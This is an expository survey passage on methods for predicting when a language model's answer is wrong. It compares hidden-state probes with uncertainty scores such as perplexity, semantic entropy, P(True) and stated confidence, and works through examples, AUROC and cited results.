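# Probes that predict wrong answers from language models, compared with uncertainty scores

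## What does it mean to predict that an answer is wrong?

Error detection for language models means estimating how likely a model's answer is to be wrong without looking up the correct one. A language model is a program that continues a text. Its false answers tend to read as fluently as its true ones, so errors are hard to spot from the wording alone. With a reliable detector, a system could withhold doubtful answers or fetch documents to check them against.

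The two main kinds of detector are uncertainty scores and probes. An uncertainty score comes from the model's output: the probabilities it gave to its words, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or its stated confidence. A probe is a small classifier that takes in the model's internal activations. Researchers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong, without changing the model. Probes often do well on their own, but it is harder to establish how much they add to uncertainty scores, which take less work to obtain. The answer depends partly on what counts as wrong and how researchers measure success.

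### From a question to a score

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, illustrate the task with the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" The model receives the question as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next; the system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Orgad and colleagues always took the most probable token (greedy decoding), while other set-ups draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $A$ of $n$ tokens to a question $Q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

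$$P(A \mid Q) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(a_j \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Many uncertainty scores start from these numbers. Perplexity, for example, measures how improbable the model's own tokens were on average.

The model passes the text through a stack of layers before it computes a probability. At each token position, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which the next layer uses to compute its own. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model used in several of these comparisons, has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, so a ten-token answer produces 280 vectors, or about a million numbers. Anyone who builds a probe therefore has to choose a layer and a position. The position limits what the vector can contain. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on self-checks for models on local devices, points out that a hidden state from before the answer reflects only the question,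 while one from after it also reflects the answer.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training finds weights $w$ that give high values to the hidden states of wrong answers and low values to those of right ones. This is logistic regression, which Orgad and colleagues ran with the default settings of a standard software library.

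Training and testing both need a correctness label for each answer, a 0 or 1 that records whether the answer agrees with a reference. In the Connecticut example, the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the reference is "Hartford", and the label is "right". If the model had written "New Haven", the label would be "wrong", and a good detector would give that answer a higher score. Labels apply to one model's answers, so each model needs its own set. Orgad and colleagues generally counted a response as right if it contained the reference answer before any competing wrong answer. They checked this rule by hand, found it accurate in almost all cases, and used a language model as judge for the one dataset where it failed. They excluded refusals. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 17 datasets, used GPT-4o-mini to assign every label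 and dropped the answers that GPT-4o-mini marked as abstentions. A detector therefore predicts which answers the labelling procedure marked as wrong, and that procedure can make mistakes.

### Who can compute which score

Li, Fang and colleagues sort detectors by the access to the model they need. Black-box detectors use only the generated text, including repeated samples and stated confidence. Gray-box detectors also need token probabilities. White-box detectors, including probes, need hidden states or other internal signals.

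Most users of commercial models cannot run probes on them, because they have no access to the hidden states. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which studies detectors for proprietary models, notes that the interfaces to these models commonly return text and sometimes the logarithms of token probabilities, but not hidden states. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) adds that white-box methods are typically feasible only for someone who hosts the model locally. Some interfaces don't return token probabilities either. Microsoft lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes a similar refusal from OpenAI's own interface for models of the GPT-5 series. A company can still read the hidden states of its own closed model.

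Training a probe also requires labelled answers, while perplexity doesn't need any. Orgad and colleagues used 10,000 training examples per dataset where the dataset was large enough, and they had to run the model and mark its answers to get them.

### Wrong, fabricated or unsupported

Most papers in this field call what they predict a hallucination, but the word has no agreed meaning. Orgad and colleagues cite a count of 31 different frameworks for it. Their own definition is the broadest and covers any error, whether a false fact, a bias or a failure of common sense, so both "New Haven" and an arithmetic mistake count as hallucinations.

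Others look for fabrication. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, separates statements that contradict established knowledge from statements that invent something, such as a name or an object. "New Haven" is a contradiction because the city exists, whereas a made-up city would be a fabrication. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested for fabrication with two public catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. They gave a model the name and description of an entry, asked for its identifier, and marked the response as an error if it contained an identifier that was not in the catalogues. A real identifier that belonged to a different entry therefore counted as correct.

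A claim can also fail because a supplied text does not support it, which matters for summaries and for systems that answer from retrieved documents. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A model that then writes "water is odorless" has hallucinated in this sense, although the statement is true. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) calls conflicts with real-world facts factuality hallucinations and conflicts with the input faithfulness hallucinations. However, the earlier *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that some authors treat the source text as the "fact", so for them factuality and faithfulness are the same.

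A result for one of these targets may not hold for another. For example, token probabilities might well be useful for detecting an invented identifier but useless for detecting that a model has departed from a document in favour of something it learned in training.

### AUROC

The standard measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers that the detector catches against the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging loosens. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than random scoring, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones.

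Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 scores higher than those at 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

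That number does not determine where to set the threshold. A threshold of 0.6 catches one of the two errors with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.35 catches both but also flags the correct answer that scored 0.5. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are. If there were 30 right answers instead of three, with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would still be 0.83. But a cut at 0.35 would flag ten right answers along with the two wrong ones, so the share of flagged answers that are wrong would fall from two in three to one in six.

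AUROC also does not measure calibration. A detector is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequency of errors, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are wrong. Dividing all five scores in the example by ten would leave their order and the AUROC unchanged, but the most suspect answer would then have a predicted 9% risk of error. Li, Ma and Wang note that a detector's practical use also depends on thresholds, calibration and the overhead of reading out hidden states, which their AUROC figures do not measure.

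### Why a probe needs a baseline

A probe's AUROC is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is a simpler detector tested on the same answers with the same labels. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.83 and the perplexity of the same answers also gives 0.83, the comparison does not show that the probe adds anything, and perplexity requires no training or access to hidden states.

How much a probe's AUROC shows depends on how well a classifier can do without the model's hidden states. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, *HARISSA* reports an AUROC of 0.74 for a small text classifier that sees only the question. On the medical questions of MedQA, the same kind of classifier gets 0.53, barely above chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.74 would therefore be unremarkable on BBH but informative on MedQA. In the identifier test of Li, Ma and Wang, the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct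 gave an AUROC of 0.94 for fabricated identifiers, but a classifier that saw only the identifier strings reached 0.98. The 0.94 therefore doesn't show that the hidden states were more useful there than on a multiple-choice test, where they gave 0.83 for wrong choices.

The choice of baseline can also make a probe look better than it is. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests a probe for a related target, whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a classifier based on word frequencies by 0.11 and one based on the model's written reasoning by 0.16. Its lead over a score from the entropy of the model's output, fitted to the same labels, was only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. With 135 families of test items, that interval is too wide to show which is better. Fitting the entropy score matters because otherwise the probe's lead could come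 from its training on labelled examples rather than its access to the hidden states.

Equal AUROCs do not prove that a probe is redundant, either. Two detectors can order the same share of pairs correctly but make mistakes on different pairs, so combining them may work better than using either alone. Li, Ma and Wang therefore measure the conditional gain, which is the rise in AUROC when they add hidden states to a detector built from the output signals (everything available without hidden states).

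### Detecting an error and knowing about it

A detector can be useful even if it relies only on something that usually accompanies truth. The claim that a model "knows" its answer is wrong is stronger, because it requires the model's hidden states to carry information about truth itself.

Orgad and colleagues offer some of the better evidence for the stronger claim. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. This raised accuracy, and the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question on which the model showed no preference for the right answer. They conclude that a model may encode the right answer and still produce a wrong one. However, the probe was trained on labels that the model does not have when it answers. Its success shows that a classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it.

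Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person may guess a birthplace. A model trained on text that often mentions "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The second error relies on a strong association with the subject, as correct answers do. To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classified an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

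For LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token's hidden state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The probability of the answer token gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49, respectively. The probe's large drop supports the recall account, but it still beat chance on associated errors, where token probability was no better than chance, so the hidden states may contain information about more than recall. The experiment tested short factual completions on two open models of seven to eight billion parameters, and the results could differ for longer answers.

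The mix of errors in a test set therefore affects a probe's measured performance. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated errors, the kind the probe handles badly. A probe that does well on questions about obscure people may miss a much larger share of the errors about famous people.

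## How are the uncertainty scores computed?

Uncertainty scores differ in how much they need beyond the answer itself. Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, semantic entropy needs several more answers to the same question, and P(True) needs a second prompt.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Connecticut?" with "New Haven." instead of Hartford. The answer has three tokens: "New" with a probability of 0.9, "Haven" with 0.5 and the full stop with 0.8. At each position, the rest of the probability belongs to tokens the model did not write. At the first position, "Hartford" has 0.1. After "New", "London" has 0.4 and "Britain" has 0.1, since New London and New Britain are also cities in Connecticut. After "New Haven", a comma has 0.2 and would have led to "New Haven, Connecticut."

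### Perplexity and the least likely token

The three probabilities multiply to 0.36, which is the probability of the whole answer. Each further token multiplies this by a number that is at most one, so long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones. To compensate, many scores use an average per token. The mean log-probability is the average of the logarithms of the token probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of its negative:

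$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p_j\right)$$

In the example, the logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223. Their mean is −0.341 and the perplexity is 1.41. Perplexity is 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 when the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity rises whenever the mean log-probability falls, so the two scores rank answers identically once the sign is reversed, and they have the same AUROC.

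Perplexity requires no extra model runs if the token probabilities are available, but it works well only sometimes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several detectors, reports an AUROC of 0.789 for perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.500, which is chance. SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia passages, and the model had to answer them without seeing the passages.

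The average can hide a low-probability token among high-probability ones. If the model had written "The capital of Connecticut is New Haven." and given each of the five opening tokens a probability of 0.99, the perplexity would fall from 1.41 to 1.14, although the model would be just as unsure about the city. The probability of the least likely token, the minimum of all $p_j$, avoids this problem because it is 0.5 for both versions of the answer.

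But a harmless choice of wording can lower the minimum. If a model begins with "Connecticut's capital" where "The capital" was more likely, that first token could have the lowest probability in the sentence. Longer texts have more chances to contain such a token.

Both scores fail when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. If each of the three tokens in "New Haven." had a probability of 0.99, the answer's perplexity would be 1.01 and its minimum token probability would be 0.99, as they would be for a well-known fact. This happened with the associated errors studied by Cheang and colleagues, which token probability detected no better than chance.

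### Token entropy

Perplexity depends only on the tokens the model wrote. Token entropy also takes the alternatives into account. At one position, with probabilities $p_i$ for all the tokens in the vocabulary, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

After "New", the probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.94 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If "Haven" kept its 0.5 but the remaining 0.5 were spread evenly over fifty tokens, the entropy would rise to 2.65 nats and the perplexity would stay the same. The other two positions have entropies of 0.33 and 0.50 nats, so the mean for the answer is 0.59 nats.

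Papers differ in which tokens they include in the score. In a study of medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) let the model write up to 20 tokens without randomness and took the mean of the entropies at each token. This needs no further samples, but it needs the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't write. If an interface returns only the few most likely alternatives, the entropy can be approximated from those.

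Token entropy cannot distinguish uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about how to phrase it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that assigns similar probabilities to "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". The first token has high entropy even though both sentences give the same answer.

### Entropy over several samples

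Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times, drawing its tokens at random, and see how much the answers vary. The variation depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "Haven" rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and that of "Britain" falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

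Ten samples at a temperature of 1 might look like this, if the full stop has a probability of 0.8 after every city and "Connecticut." is certain after the comma:

| Answer | Samples | Probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Haven. | 4 | 0.36 | −0.34 |
| New Haven, Connecticut. | 2 | 0.09 | −0.48 |
| New London. | 3 | 0.29 | −0.41 |
| Hartford. | 1 | 0.08 | −1.26 |

The entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers is a sum with too many terms to compute, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. The average of $-\ln P(A \mid Q)$ over the samples estimates this entropy, and is 1.52 here. Length is again a problem, because each "New Haven, Connecticut." sample counts as 2.41 in the average and each "New Haven." sample counts as 1.02, although both name the same city.

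Length-normalized entropy divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens before averaging. With $M$ samples, where sample $m$ has $n_m$ tokens, it is

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{j=1}^{n_m}\ln p_{m,j}$$

which comes to 0.48 for the ten samples in the table. Kuhn and his co-authors' source for this score is a 2020 paper by Malinin and Gales, who used an ensemble of several models, whereas later work mostly samples from one. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the division assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, and that it has little theoretical justification. In their tests it made a large difference on CoQA, where reference answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where they are nearly all short.

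The extra samples do not always help. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length-normalized entropy over ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.617 for Llama across three datasets, compared with 0.725 for the perplexity of a single answer. When the prompt included five example answers, entropy had 0.759 and perplexity 0.784. The examples probably made the model's phrasing more uniform, leaving less variation unrelated to the facts. For Mistral without examples, entropy did better than perplexity, with 0.633 compared with 0.570.

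Length-normalized entropy also does not measure whether the answers have the same meaning. Ten phrasings of "Hartford" could score the same as ten different cities if their tokens were equally improbable.

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency is the share of samples that match the answer being tested. Six of the ten samples name New Haven, so the answer "New Haven" has a self-consistency of 0.6. The score doesn't require token probabilities, so it can be computed for any model that returns text.

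Mishra and colleagues drew three samples at a temperature of 0.7 and measured the fraction that agreed with the answer the model gave without randomness. Three samples allow only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so many answers will have the same score. More samples give a finer scale but take more compute.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a match, which is easy for a multiple-choice letter but not for a sentence. One of the baselines in *Semantic Uncertainty* avoids this decision by measuring how many words the samples have in common, in the same order. However, this measure rates "New Haven" as more similar to "New London" than to "Hartford" because the first two share a word, even though the three cities are equally different as answers.

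Agreement between sampled answers is not evidence of truth when the model tends to give a wrong answer. In the example, the right answer, "Hartford.", has a self-consistency of only 0.1, so the score would rate it as far more uncertain than the wrong answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy combines the two ideas by measuring how widely the samples are spread over meanings instead of wordings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. The computation has three steps.

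First, the system samples several answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten at a temperature of 1. They also sampled one at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and the correctness label applies to that answer. Kuhn and colleagues had found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best on TriviaQA, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones produced too many poor answers.

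Next, it groups answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts one must accept both. "New Haven." and "New Haven, Connecticut." therefore go in one group, and "New London." goes in another. A second model judges entailment, and it is given the question as well because a city name alone does not state anything. Kuhn and his co-authors used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to classify pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They checked it by hand on 300 generated answers and found an accuracy of 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5, which they prompted to judge whether one answer entails the other.

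The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Grouping ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all have different meanings. Each comparison is made in both directions.

The last step computes the entropy of the groups. If $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

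$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

The ten samples fall into groups of six, three and one. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the terms are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, and the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. Without grouping, the four wordings would have given 1.28. Grouping makes a larger difference in an example from *Semantic Uncertainty*, where a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Grouping lowers the entropy there from 0.94 to 0.33.

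The main version in Farquhar and colleagues' paper computes each group's probability by adding up the length-normalized probabilities of its answers, then rescaling the totals so that they sum to one. Their discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, as above, and needs only the text. They found it performed about as well.

Papers that report semantic entropy also differ in other details of the calculation. Kuhn and colleagues estimated it as the plain average of $-\ln p(c)$ over the groups, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that average is 1.34 instead of 0.90. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), which trains probes to predict semantic entropy, describes the discrete version, but its printed formula divides by the number of groups instead of the number of samples. Taken literally, the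 formula would give New Haven a probability of 6/3. Semantic entropies from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

#### Results and cost

In the original experiments with OPT, an open 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting these meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, so much of the benefit there came from grouping the answers by meaning. On CoQA, counting gave only 0.66.

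Farquhar and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for length-normalized entropy without grouping, which they call naive entropy. The answers were full sentences, so the grouping had plenty of variation in wording to remove.

Sampling takes most of the computation, which Kossen and colleagues estimate at five to ten times that of a single answer. Grouping the answers adds little if the entailment model is small. Long answers take more computation because a paragraph contains many claims that may agree in part. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. They averaged the semantic entropy over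 the questions for each claim.

Sampling can also miss alternatives. In the example, New Britain has a probability of 9%, so there is a 39% chance that it appears in none of ten samples.

#### How semantic entropy fails

If all ten samples are "New Haven", they form one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. Ten samples of "Hartford" also score 0. The score measures whether the model's answers vary, so it will be low when the model has learned a mistake and repeats it.

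Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are arbitrary, so that another random draw could change them. In one of their examples, a model names the target of a cancer drug correctly on some attempts and names a closely related mutation on others. They exclude systematic reasoning failures and errors learned from training data. Their tests still counted every wrong answer, and they take the high AUROC as a sign that a large share of the errors were arbitrary. That is plausible for the models they tested, all from 2023, but newer models may make a different mix of errors.

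The grouping can also fail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". These answers are consistent, but they ended up in separate groups because the year does not imply the full date, so the semantic entropy was high.

Semantic entropy also depends on the number of possible answers. A question that allows only "yes" or "no" cannot have a semantic entropy above 0.69, the value for an even split. A pure guess on such a question therefore looks less uncertain than the Connecticut example at 0.90. Kossen and colleagues noticed this effect in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset whose many yes-no questions tended to have lower semantic entropy.

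Semantic entropy scores the question rather than a particular answer, so it is 0.90 whether the system shows the user "New Haven" or "Hartford". Self-consistency would differ between the two answers.

### P(True)

P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model the question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability of the token "(A)". For Connecticut, the prompt would contain the question and "New Haven", and a model that evaluates the answer well should put most of the probability on "(B)".

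They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, school mathematics and programming. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 50%. Showing the model five of its own samples as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them improved P(True) considerably for short answers and less for programs and mathematical solutions. Including 20 worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration and did less for the ranking of right and wrong answers.

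Larger models were generally better at the task. But Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size judged answers from small models more easily than answers from large ones. They suggest that a model's own answers may be hard to judge because they lie close to what it would rate as correct, or because it is overconfident about them.

Later papers use the name P(True) for quite different prompts:

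| Paper | Sampled answers in the prompt | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | None or five | None or 20 |
| Kuhn and colleagues | Several | 10 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | All those used for semantic entropy | Up to 20 |
| Kossen and colleagues | Several | Several |
| Mishra and colleagues | None | None |

In Kossen and colleagues' version, each worked example consists of a question, the model's answer, further samples and a correctness label. From these examples, the model can learn that an answer is probably wrong if the samples disagree, so the score contains much of the information in semantic entropy. The method also needs labelled answers, and because of the sampling it takes about as much computation as semantic entropy.

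Mishra and colleagues instead ask the model a yes-no question about whether an answer is medically correct. They compute P(True) by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.56 and "No" has 0.24, P(True) is 0.70. This takes one short run of the model and no labels. The answers came from rewritten exam material, so the task also differs from having a model judge its own answers.

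A weak result for one version of P(True) is therefore little evidence about another. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.698 for P(True), using a prompt with samples and labelled examples. They sometimes had to use fewer examples because the prompt became too long. They also found that P(True) improved with model size, and they expect that it could become more competitive in very capable models.

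All versions of the scores have trouble with misconceptions, because a model that has learned a false answer is likely to rate it as true. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In the paper's tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, P(True) and semantic entropy missed many errors that probes detected. On ordinary questions, the scores did as well as the probes.

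### Verbalized confidence

The simplest way to get an uncertainty score is to ask the model for one. If the model outputs "New Haven, 95%", the detector assigns the answer a 5% risk of error. This method requires only a few extra tokens and works through any interface.

Lin, Hilton and Evans first trained a language model to state its confidence in its answers in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), using arithmetic problems. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) studied models tuned with human feedback, which can distort token probabilities. It found that stated confidence could be better calibrated than those probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of prompting, sampling and combining answers. It found that stated confidence was often too high, although more capable models tended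 to be better calibrated.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 four-option questions and asked for each answer with a probability from 0 to 100% that it was right. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A wrong answer given at 95% has a squared difference of 0.90, compared with 0.06 for one given at 25%. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875.

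Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored 0.121 at high effort. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it does not measure how well stated confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

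Models still often state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from six companies, counted 167 wrong answers in one of its test conditions. The models had stated a confidence above 80 for 120 of them, or 72%, and below 50 for only 15. The AUROC could still be good if the models had stated even higher confidence for their right answers.

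A model's estimates of its own chance of success can be poorly calibrated but still rank problems better than chance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate that chance for each. The model settled nine (10%) of the 87 that remained after an audit, against an average estimate of 62%. The AUROC of the estimates was 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems with an estimate of 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

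The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and some of them used related proofs. The model also made its estimates before attempting the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished answer. Still, the result shows that someone could use such estimates to decide which problems to try first without trusting them as probabilities.

For small models, even the ranking can be poor. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters gave close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. When nearly every answer has the same score, almost all pairs of right and wrong answers are tied, and the AUROC stays near 0.5. In these models, the entropy of the token probabilities separated right from wrong answers considerably better and required no more computation.

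The models may still have the relevant information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the hidden states that tracks accuracy and another that tracks stated confidence. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so a change along the accuracy direction would barely affect the signal for stated confidence.

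Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training led a model to state low confidence in most of its wrong answers, without reducing the accuracy of its reasoning. Like a correctness probe, this training normally requires answers already marked right or wrong, so the score loses some of its advantage in simplicity over a probe.

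## How much better is a probe on the dataset it was trained on?

A correctness probe usually detects errors better than uncertainty scores do when it is tested on questions from the dataset it was trained on, but the size of its lead varies. In tests by Orgad and colleagues, the lead in AUROC was about 0.3 for questions about pronouns and averaged 0.05 for factual questions. In two tests on trivia, the probe had no lead. The result also depends on which tokens each detector uses and which scores the researchers include.

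### Building the probe

To build a correctness probe, researchers have the model answer many questions and mark each answer. For most datasets, Orgad and colleagues used 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. For arithmetic, they had only about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing.

They then stored one hidden state per answer. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, 10,000 answers give a table with 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels. With one weight for each number in the hidden state, logistic regression could easily fit chance patterns in the training set, so the software penalizes large weights.

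The researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Orgad and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training answers as validation data, kept the layer whose probe did best on them, and then measured the AUROC on the test questions. If they had used the test questions to choose the layer, the AUROC would have been too high, because the best of 32 layers scores highest partly by luck.

If a dataset has several answers to the same question, they should all go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a probe could be tested on questions that were also in its training set. Cho and colleagues did this for TruthfulQA, which supplies right and wrong answers to each question.

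A probe may not need thousands of labels. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues compressed each hidden state to the eight dimensions that varied most closely with the labels. Logistic regression on these eight numbers had an AUROC of 0.79 with 25 labelled answers, 0.87 with 100 and 0.89 with 400. A simpler detector did as well or slightly better. It averages the hidden states of right and wrong answers separately, then scores a new answer by which average is closer. With 400 labels, its AUROC was 0.91. However, the dataset supplied these answers, and the model's own errors may take more labels to detect.

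### Earlier probes

One of the best-known early probes is SAPLMA, from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Azaria and Mitchell collected true and false statements on various topics, fed them to a model one at a time, and trained a small neural network on the hidden states. The probe therefore learned to classify statements from a dataset as true or false rather than to detect the model's own mistakes.

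In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on a model's final layer to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar studied the model's own answers in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023). According to Orgad and colleagues, Snyder and colleagues probed both the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer.

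### Choosing the layer and the token

The best layer for a probe is usually in the middle of the model or somewhat later. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.59 at the first layer, 0.92 at layer 16 and 0.87 at the last. In all their models with at least a billion parameters, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through. The final layers probably lose some of the information the probe uses as they prepare the next-token prediction.

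A probe's performance also depends on which token it is trained on. Most earlier work used the last token of the answer or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues added the exact answer tokens, the tokens that, if replaced, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" qualifies. When they trained a probe at every position, the AUROC was fairly high right after the question and fell as the model wrote. It peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again near the end, but not as high.

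A system has to find these tokens before it can use them. Orgad and colleagues used simple rules for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, they searched the response for the reference answer. If it was absent, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, with up to five attempts, and dropped the question if this failed. A detector in real use would have no reference answer to search for. That may not be a serious obstacle, because in a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the four models found the exact answer in their own responses 95% to 99% of the time.

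### Results on three datasets

Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Their main results cover the two tuned models on TriviaQA, Winobias and a set of arithmetic word problems. Winobias tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to, such as "she" in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design."

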